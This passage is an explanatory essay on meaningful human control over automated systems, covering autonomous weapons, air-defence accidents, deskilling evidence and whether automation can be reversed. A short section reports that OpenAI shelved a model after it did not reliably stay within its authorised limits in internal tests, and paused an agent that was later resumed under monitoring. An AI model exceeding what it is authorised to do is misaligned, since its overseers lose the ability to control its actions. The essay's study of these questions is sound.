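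Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted by Willison, concluded that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in and increasingly are not. That seems right for a program with tests as thorough as Bun's. The port removed an obstacle that the four premises leave out but that often decides whether a system is replaced, which is the year of skilled work that nobody will pay for. TSB had paid for that work, but it had not tested its two data centres running together and had no way to return to the old system. AI that wrote the new platform's code more cheaply would not have provided either.

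## What meaningful human control is, and how it can be lost while a human stays in place

People can lose control of a task without ever clearly handing it over to a machine. A person may keep pressing the same button for years while software takes over most of the judgement that used to come before pressing it. People who debate autonomous weapons have examined this problem unusually closely because a mistake with such weapons can kill someone.

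An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target remotely is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in April 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what that meant, and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not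 control the weapon in any useful sense. Such control is nominal, because the person takes part in the decision but makes no real difference to it.

Writers on autonomous weapons commonly describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation.

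These terms describe a person's place in the sequence but not their influence on the result. An operator in the loop who approves hundreds of targets a day may have very little influence. A commander who limits a weapon to ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea is out of the loop once it starts, but those limits have already ruled out most of what could go wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control that does not depend on whether a person is in the loop. They adapted it from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has this kind of control, since they would leave it at home if the forecast changed. Someone who washes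 their hands compulsively lacks it, because they would go on washing them whatever they learned about germs.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems, including the machines, their operators and the organisation around them. They set two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those facts were different, it would behave differently.
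- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

A modern lift meets both conditions reasonably well without an operator. Its doors reopen when someone stands in the way, and an inspector who knows how it works has certified it as safe. Meaningful control therefore does not require a person in the loop, nor is having one enough to ensure it.

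### Two seconds to approve a target

Suppose an operator sees a lorry outlined on a screen, with a score of 94 percent beside it, and has two seconds to approve or reject the attack. One way to check for tracking is to change a single relevant fact, so that the lorry is carrying families instead of ammunition. If the screen would look the same and the operator would still approve, the operator's reasons have no effect. The software might still distinguish the two cases, in which case the system would track that fact without the operator's help.

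Tracing also fails for this operator, who does not know why the software chose the lorry or how often it is wrong. It may succeed for someone else, such as an officer who knew the error rate and set the two-second limit anyway. But the officer may have relied on the manufacturer's assurances, while the manufacturer relied on the army to use the product only as the manual described. In that case, perhaps nobody understood enough to answer for the attack. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

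An operator needs both time and information to judge a target. An outline and a score are not enough information, however long the operator has, and two seconds is too short to make much use of live video. Even an operator with enough of both may approve a bad target because the machine has usually been right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Approval rates do little to show whether operators are checking the software's proposals. If the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, a perfect checker approves 950, while an operator who never looks approves all 1,000 and is still right 95 percent of the time. Better software makes the difference harder to see. With one error in 1,000 proposals, an operator who handles 50 a day would meet a mistake about once in 20 working days, and might never learn which proposal was wrong. An army could get a better measure by mixing known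 false targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published anonymous accounts by Israeli intelligence officers who had used Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. The officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said they knew that the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten. The Israeli military denied this account, saying that the system was only a database and that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each attack but barely checked whether the target was a militant.

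### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have used automated systems for decades because an incoming missile may leave them less than a minute to respond. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 such systems and several accidents. They conclude that a crew needs to understand how the system chooses targets, its known weaknesses and the surrounding situation, and be able to question its output. They also found that automation had left operators with a smaller role that was harder to perform, because they had only seconds to judge the output of a process they could not follow.

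Two of the accidents involved the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery.

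A British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad and did not reflect the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado sent no reply to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because of a fault. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

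On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Unlike the crew in Kuwait, who had approved the machine's mistake, the officer did not realise that the order would start an attack.

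In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It noted that designers had built the system for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic response makes sense. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy fired only nine ballistic missiles at forces the Patriot defended.

Those numbers affect how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four mistakes would have made up less than half a percent of alarms. Trusting the screen would therefore have been far more dangerous in the actual war than in the one the designers expected. The board recommended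 involving operators more, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Accident reports are a biased sample, because a crew that correctly overrules its machine seldom prompts an inquiry. Bode and Watts therefore cannot show how often control comes to exist in name only. They argue more broadly that governments have accepted these systems for so long that the operator's reduced role has become a standard for what counts as human control. If they are right, diplomats may write that standard into the rules for future weapons without anyone having chosen it.

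### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 that meaningful human control is the wrong thing to demand, because people under pressure make many mistakes and an automated weapon might make fewer. She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. People would still make the strategic decisions, but a weapon could carry out an attack without further approval if tests had shown that it did so better than people in the same conditions. She did not suggest that any weapon with AI would pass.

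An earlier air defence disaster supports her view. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The navy's investigation attributed the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. More human involvement would not have helped, because the crew misreported what the system had recorded correctly.

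Defenders of meaningful human control can accept much of this. A certified weapon would satisfy both tracking and tracing if it responded to the relevant facts and its certifier understood it and accepted responsibility. Cummings's objection therefore counts against requiring a person to approve every attack, but much less against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition.

People still disagree over what a certificate can cover. Test results apply to the conditions of the test, and in 2003 the Patriot operated in conditions its designers had not planned for. An enemy will also change the conditions deliberately, for instance by hiding weapons in civilian vehicles. Commanders must also weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack, and that advantage can change within hours. Testing can show how often a weapon hits the right object, but not whether a particular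 attack will be worth the harm. Certification is therefore more convincing for weapons that shoot down missiles over open water than for weapons that attack people in a town.

### Reasons that nobody listed

Kuilman raises a difficulty for tracking. Designers who want a system to respond to the relevant reasons must first know what those reasons are, and nobody can list them all beforehand. A team might program a weapon to spare hospitals, ambulances and anyone who surrenders, but not think of two armed men carrying an injured child towards a checkpoint, a sight that might lead a soldier to hold fire. People also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and those who live with a system may notice some that its designers missed.

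His remedy is to let people contest a system's decisions, so that missing reasons come to light. This suits a benefits office, where a claimant can appeal and officials can correct the rule. It helps much less with weapons, because the weapon may have killed the person with the best reason to object.

One reply is to shorten the list of relevant reasons by restricting where the system may operate. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, proposed in 2022 that designers specify a "moral operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which a system can act acceptably as well as reliably. Far fewer reasons are relevant to a weapon that may only intercept missiles at sea than to one that may attack vehicles in a city. Defenders can add that nobody gives soldiers a complete list either. Armies judge soldiers by how they respond to the cases that arise, and a system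 can likewise track reasons to a greater or lesser degree.

With this restriction, the only task designers cannot finish in advance is noticing when conditions have moved outside the permitted domain. For example, a fishing boat may drift into the empty stretch of sea. Unless the weapon can reliably detect this, someone who knows the limits and has time to act has to be watching.

### What states have agreed

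Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add rules on autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

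In September 2026 an expert group under the convention adopted a report on what such rules might contain. A draft from the previous December, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

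Several of these cuts directly affect tracing. A commander can hardly answer for a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict or explain. Designers also made some of the important choices, including the broad criteria for recognising missiles, long before the Patriot crews reached Kuwait. In a working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed the predictability and traceability requirements as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC (2026)). The report did keep part of the idea. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

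Governments that accepted the report disagree about what it requires. Russia told the same meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Türkiye, according to another automatically generated United Nations transcript, denied that the wording creates any new legal standard or requires constant direct control. Under those readings, a government could claim that giving an operator two seconds to decide satisfies the text, though it would still have to show that the attack was lawful.

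By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including more than half of the parties to the convention (70), according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states as a treaty does.

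The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible instrument. The expert group may recommend making it binding, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that this option is still open. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the push for binding rules.

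Supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members without binding the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

The United States holds that existing law is sufficient. The Department of Defense issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target or ban fully autonomous weapons, which is partly why Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in such weapons led to a dispute with the department. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before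 development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from that review, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The Patriot crew that had a minute to decide about the Tornado worked under a similar arrangement.

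## Is the move from human control to automation a one-way step?

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a person in the loop, but that person's control was largely nominal. An army that noticed this might decide to give the judgement back to its operators. According to the one-way argument, it would often be too late, because automating a task destroys the means of going back. The argument has four premises:

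1. People who stop doing a task lose the skill.
2. Organisations stop training newcomers and abolish the posts in which they would have learned.
3. The work grows until it is too fast or too plentiful for people to handle.
4. Competitors that stay automated punish anyone who returns to human labour.

The conclusion that return to human control becomes unavailable does not follow from the four premises, because each describes something that makes return harder but not how much harder. People might need a month to recover a lost skill, or a generation. The argument therefore depends on how large each effect is and whether the effects reinforce one another.

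### What happens to a skill that nobody uses

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. It deals mainly with industrial plants where operators monitor automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

When experienced operators move a plant to a new level of output, they make very few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners adjust too far, correct too far the other way, and leave the output swinging around the target. Bainbridge argues that the judgement of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice. Someone who ran a plant well by hand may therefore handle it like a beginner after years of watching a machine run it. They will also have to take over in an emergency, which usually calls for more skill than normal running.

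Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. When they take over, they also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, however skilled they are.

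Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Those operators could evidently still run the plant themselves, and manual control was still available to them.

Her paper is a short theoretical argument that draws on earlier studies. It gives good reasons to expect skill to fade but does not measure how quickly it fades or returns. The speed of its return matters more to the argument that automation is a one-way step. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, so a veteran whose skill has faded will usually regain it faster than a beginner would learn it.

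Later evidence from offices tends to support Bainbridge. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software did worse on audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. In another study they cite, as financial professionals relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers' data and about how to work without AI. The auditors who used different software may have differed in other ways, and self-reports are weak evidence of ability.

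Losing a skill is not always regrettable. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a programmer who has become worse at writing code alone may still produce better code with an AI assistant than they ever did without one. The loss becomes serious when the person has to judge the machine's work or manage without the machine.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

A study of Polish doctors became the most cited evidence that AI can erode professional skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

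*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

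Before the doctors had the software, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it either, according to the researchers' statistical model.

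A later Norwegian trial tested the effect of removing the software altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is quicker to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory test. The different measures mean that the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable, but the changes within each row are informative.

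| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The Norwegian doctors showed no statistically significant change between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have grown used to leaving part of the search to the software. If that habit disappears once the software is gone, the doctors had become less attentive but could still find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors may have become less focused and motivated, which is easier to reverse than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. Three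 months would also be a short time to forget a skill practised for decades.

The Polish figures have another possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if busier doctors searched less carefully, detection would have fallen even if AI had no effect on doctors' skill. Randomised trials had found that AI software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors who used it found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, no more than they had found without it a few months earlier. Something may have lowered detection on all days in the second period, or the software may have been making up for part of a real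 decline in the doctors' own performance, and the study's data fit either explanation.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a change small enough to be due to chance. It fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

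The Norwegian trial is inconclusive. For experienced doctors, its margin of error is roughly compatible with a fall from 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, and the trial did not randomise the order of the periods. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after doctors began using the software, though their growing experience could have hidden a loss.

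*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The research as a whole makes it plausible that doctors who routinely use AI perform worse without it. There is no evidence that such a decline is permanent, but nobody has yet followed doctors who used AI for ten years and then lost access to it.

### When nobody trains the next generation

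The colonoscopy evidence does little to test the premise that training disappears, because all the doctors had learned at least part of their craft without AI. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge warned that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators who never learned those skills cannot relearn them if a plant returns to manual control.

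The time needed to rebuild a profession depends on how many members remain to teach. Suppose a service has the 40 specialists it needs and stops recruiting when it automates. Two retire each year. Training takes five years, and each specialist can train two people at a time.

- **After 10 years**, 20 specialists remain. They can train 40 newcomers, so the service could be back at full strength in five years.
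- **After 18 years**, four remain. They can train eight people, which makes 12 after five years. Those 12 can train 24 more, which makes 36 after ten years. The service needs a third round and reaches full strength only after 15 years.
- **After 20 years**, nobody remains, and the service has to find teachers elsewhere.

These figures exclude retirements during retraining, which would make the later cases worse. Waiting from year 10 to year 18 triples the time needed to return to human control, although the service would notice nothing unusual in those years if its machines worked well. A survey of the specialists' skill in year 18 might also be reassuring, since the four who remain could be excellent.

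When an organization loses its specialists, their skill may survive elsewhere. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, but resumed in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy could disrupt the satellite signals. The navy could return to the method because international rules still required merchant officers to learn it, so teachers and textbooks were available.

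AI may also affect how well newcomers learn while training continues. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI tool helped students write useful comments on one another's work. When the researchers removed the tool, the comments became shorter and more generic. The students had evidently relied on the tool without learning to write useful comments on their own, though the study did not follow them for long.

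The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. But an average of 17 months passed between those two periods, and junior doctors might be expected to improve in that time. The group's overall rate rose, but Pedersen and colleagues found almost no improvement once they allowed for differences between doctors. That estimate did not adjust for differences between the patients in the two periods. The AI may have slowed the doctors' learning, or they may already have reached a plateau. Finding out would require a comparison group that trained for the same 17 months without AI.

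### Work that outgrows people

Speed is a different obstacle from volume, because extra staff cannot help when a decision has to come within a fraction of a second. Bainbridge discusses plants where a failure can become dangerous within seconds, such as pressurised-water nuclear reactors. She concludes that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

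In cases like this, automation does a task that people could never have done. A society that wanted human control over the response would have to give up the plant, or redesign it so that failures develop more slowly. People can go back only by giving up what the machine made possible. That could be easy for a stock exchange, which could slow its trading down, and very hard for a country that gets most of its electricity from such reactors.

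High volume is a less rigid barrier to restoring human control, because people can still check some of the cases. Suppose 20 bank employees each check 100 payments a day, and the bank then automates the work and checks 200,000 a day instead of 2,000. Checking them all by hand would take 2,000 employees, but the original 20 could still check the 1% that involve the most money or look most unusual. The bank would have to accept more fraud among the rest, or apply a simple rule to them, such as a limit on the amount.

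The premise about volume is therefore strongest where the extra work is necessary and impossible to rank by importance, but often it is neither. Organisations do more of a task when it takes less money or effort, and some of the extra work may be worth little or even do harm.

### Competitors who stay automated

A translation agency might pay 30 for a page of human translation and 20 for a page that a machine translates and an employee briefly checks. If its competitors use machines and charge 25, the agency loses 5 on every page it gives back to its translators, unless customers will pay more for human work. The agency may therefore be unable to return to human translation even if it still employs excellent translators.

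This pressure depends on who else must follow the same rule. If a law required a human translator for every court document, all agencies would face the cost of 30 translators and could raise their prices together. The bans on white phosphorus matches worked this way. The pressure is harder to remove between countries because no legislature has authority over all of them. An army that slowed its air defences could not rely on its enemies to do the same.

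Competition also puts pressure only on organisations that have competitors, and a tax office, court or exam board cannot lose its customers to a faster rival. Public bodies may still face pressure to save money, but their governments can choose to pay more. Several of the best-documented reversals come from the public sector, so they are a poor test of the premise about competition.

### England's exam grades

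In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then used a statistical model to set the final grades, mainly by fitting each school's ranking to the results of its earlier pupils. An outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could therefore receive a lower grade than their teacher had estimated.

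Pupils received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' grades. It relied more on the teachers' estimates for small classes because statistics about them were unreliable. Private schools had more small classes, so they benefited more often. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party joined the criticism. Scotland had abandoned a similar approach two days before the English results. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave pupils their teachers' grades, or the model's grade where it was higher.

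The reversal was quick because Ofqual already held a teacher's grade for every pupil and only had to use those grades instead of the model's. The teachers were also still in their jobs, and the model had been in use for only one summer. If schools had submitted only rankings, the government could not have obtained teachers' grades in four days.

This return to human judgement raised the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades from about 28 percent under the model to about 38 percent, compared with about 25 percent the year before. Many more pupils than expected qualified for their chosen universities, and some courses ran out of room. Ofqual's reversal also restored a different form of human judgement from the exams that the model had replaced. The older system, in which examiners mark exam papers, did not return until 2022 because of the pandemic.

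### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, which began on a large scale in 2016. A computer compared the income people had declared to the welfare department with the yearly income in their tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the department spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

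Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly declared no income while unemployed. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation applied that average to the fortnights when they were unemployed, so they appeared to have received too much benefit.

Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and often asked employers for payslips. At the scheme's height, the department started about 20,000 reviews a week. It did this by dropping the most time-consuming work and leaving people to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

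Courts eventually forced a change. Members of an administrative tribunal had found in 2017 that an average did not prove a debt, but the department did not appeal or change its method. Victoria Legal Aid then supported two women who took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019, about three years after the scheme's full launch, the department stopped raising debts from averages alone, and about a week later the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, condemned the scheme in 2023.

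The department still employed experienced compliance officers who could do the work, and some of them had told their managers that the new method was wrong. They could not have checked 20,000 cases a week by the old method, but the volume was that high only because the department had stopped checking properly. Nobody needed to take over that volume, so the limit on how many cases staff could check did not prevent the reversal.

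The officers' skill did not bring about the reversal either. The reversal took three years because the people harmed by the scheme had little power over those who ran it. The department gave up one method of turning a mismatch into a debt, but it did not give up automation, since it could still use computers to find mismatches.

### The US Navy's throttles

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The crew controlled steering and speed through touchscreens. A sailor trying to slow the ship slowed only one of its two propellers, because their controls were not linked at the time. The other propeller kept pushing, which made the ship turn faster.

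Anyone on the bridge can see and feel when one of two physical levers is further forward than the other. Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* reports that the investigators of a collision concluded that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The collision had other causes, including poor training.

The navy asked its crews what they wanted. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes the admiral in charge of the shipbuilding programme, who summed up their reply as "just give us the throttles that we can use". In August 2019, two years after the collision, the navy announced that it would put levers back on destroyers with the touchscreen system. The admiral described the equipment as a kit that would be fairly easy to install, and the navy planned to install the first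 one in the summer of 2020.

The rest of the fleet took much longer. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from the destroyer *Fitzgerald* practising in a laboratory in May 2023, nearly four years after the announcement, because their ship did not yet have the new bridge system. They expected to use it on board the following year. The process was this slow even though the navy owned the ships, wanted the change and could order it.

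Sailors had gone on steering and setting the speed throughout, and only the controls had changed, so missing skill does not explain the delay. The case is weak evidence about returning from automation, because the touchscreens gave sailors a worse way to do a task but did not do the task for them. The navy also kept the touchscreens and added levers beside them. The case does show how long a simple physical change can take when engineers have to design, test and install it on many ships and train each crew.

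### Stopping a system and restoring the people

A decision to stop a machine can take effect within seconds, but it does not provide people who can do the machine's work. Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the difference. The company paused a long-running agent, an AI system that carries out many steps without a person directing each one, and later restored it under monitoring. It also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but that in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

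Both decisions are evidence that a developer can stop once it has started. The shelved model is also some evidence against the premise about competition, because OpenAI gave up a planned release despite having strong rivals. But the sacrifice was limited, because the company already had an earlier Astra model on the market and could release a successor later.

Neither decision tested whether people could take work back. No customer had come to depend on the unreleased model, so people had no work to take over. The agent had been doing work, but it resumed after the pause, under closer watch. That may have been sensible, but it left open what would have happened if the pause had lasted for years.

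England's exams were unusual because stopping the model and restoring human judgement were almost the same step. Restoring human judgement usually takes much more work than stopping the system. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic software this afternoon and then need months to hire people to read the scans. If it had assumed that being able to switch off the software meant it could go back to human readers, it would discover the mistake only when it needed them.

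It also matters whether people can retrain before the machine is switched off. An organisation that plans its return to human control can keep the machine running while people train, and hand over the work gradually. If it has to stop using the machine at once, because the machine has become dangerous or a court has banned it, the organisation must rely on whatever skill it has left while people retrain.

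### Why going back takes a stronger push

Suppose an organisation plans ten years ahead. Automating a task would cost it 10 units of money. Returning to human work later would cost 30, because it would have to recruit, train and rebuild. Each is a one-time cost, while automation brings a benefit or harm every year.

Over ten years, automating is worthwhile if its advantage is above 1 a year, or more than 10 in total. Returning to human control is worthwhile if the disadvantage of staying automated is above 3 a year, or more than 30 in total. Between those two points, the best decision depends on whether the organisation has already automated.

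| Yearly effect of automation | Organisation that still works by hand | Organisation that has already automated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | Automates | Stays automated |
| Gain of 0.5 | Stays manual | Stays automated |
| Loss of 2 | Stays manual | Stays automated |
| Loss of 4 | Stays manual | Returns |

This effect is called hysteresis. An organisation that automates for a gain of 2 a year and later finds itself losing 2 a year will stay automated, because going back would cost 30 and avoid a loss of only 20. It will stay even though it would never have automated under the new conditions. This can happen even if its managers are not lazy, stubborn or attached to the money they have already spent.

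The organisation puts up with a loss of 2 a year because it does not yet have enough reason to return to human control. At a loss of 4 it would go back without anyone forcing it. An outsider who sees it tolerate the smaller loss might wrongly conclude that it cannot return.

The gap between the two points can widen. If the organisation plans only five years ahead, automation is worthwhile at an advantage above 2 a year, and return only at a disadvantage above 6. The cost of return may also rise as trained staff leave. If it grows by 3 a year, it will reach 45 after five years, and an organisation planning ten years ahead will then gain from return only at a disadvantage above 4.5 a year. The quality of the automated work could therefore decline slowly for a long time without the decline ever justifying the rising cost of return.

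Whether an organisation returns to human control also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose automation does harm worth 5 a year, but 4 of that falls on people outside the organisation. The managers see a loss of 1, which is below the 3 that would make them return. If a court makes them pay for all the harm, their loss rises to 5 and they go back. Robodebt roughly followed this pattern. The debts brought in money for the government while other people bore the harm, until legal action made the harm costly for the government too.

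The example leaves out discounting, which would give later years less weight, and it assumes that managers know the figures in advance. Real organisations seldom know what returning to human control would cost, because they have never tried it. They may overestimate the cost and keep the automated system longer than they should, or underestimate it and automate too readily.

### When a costly return becomes impossible

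In the numerical example, a large enough loss always makes the organisation return to human control. Return is impossible only if no amount of money could achieve it, at least in the time available. Four conditions can cause this, and they are most dangerous in combination.

The first condition for a one-way step is that nobody can do the work or teach it, and nobody has recorded it well enough for others to learn. The skill has to be missing everywhere the organisation could look, which was not true of navigation by the stars. Even then, people might rediscover it, but that could take decades.

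The second condition is enough time. Suppose a water company needs five years to rebuild its workforce, and its city can manage for three days without water. If the company has to stop its automatic controls tomorrow, it cannot return to manual control in time, however much it is willing to pay. It could return if the controls stayed safe enough to run for another five years. An organisation that has shown only that it could retrain people has therefore not shown that it could cope with a sudden failure.

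The third condition is that people have come to depend on something only the machine can do. If a task requires a reaction within a thousandth of a second, for example, no amount of retraining will enable human operators to do it. To end the automation, people would have to give up the activity and everything built around it. That is physically possible in most cases, but it may not be a real choice if the activity keeps people alive.

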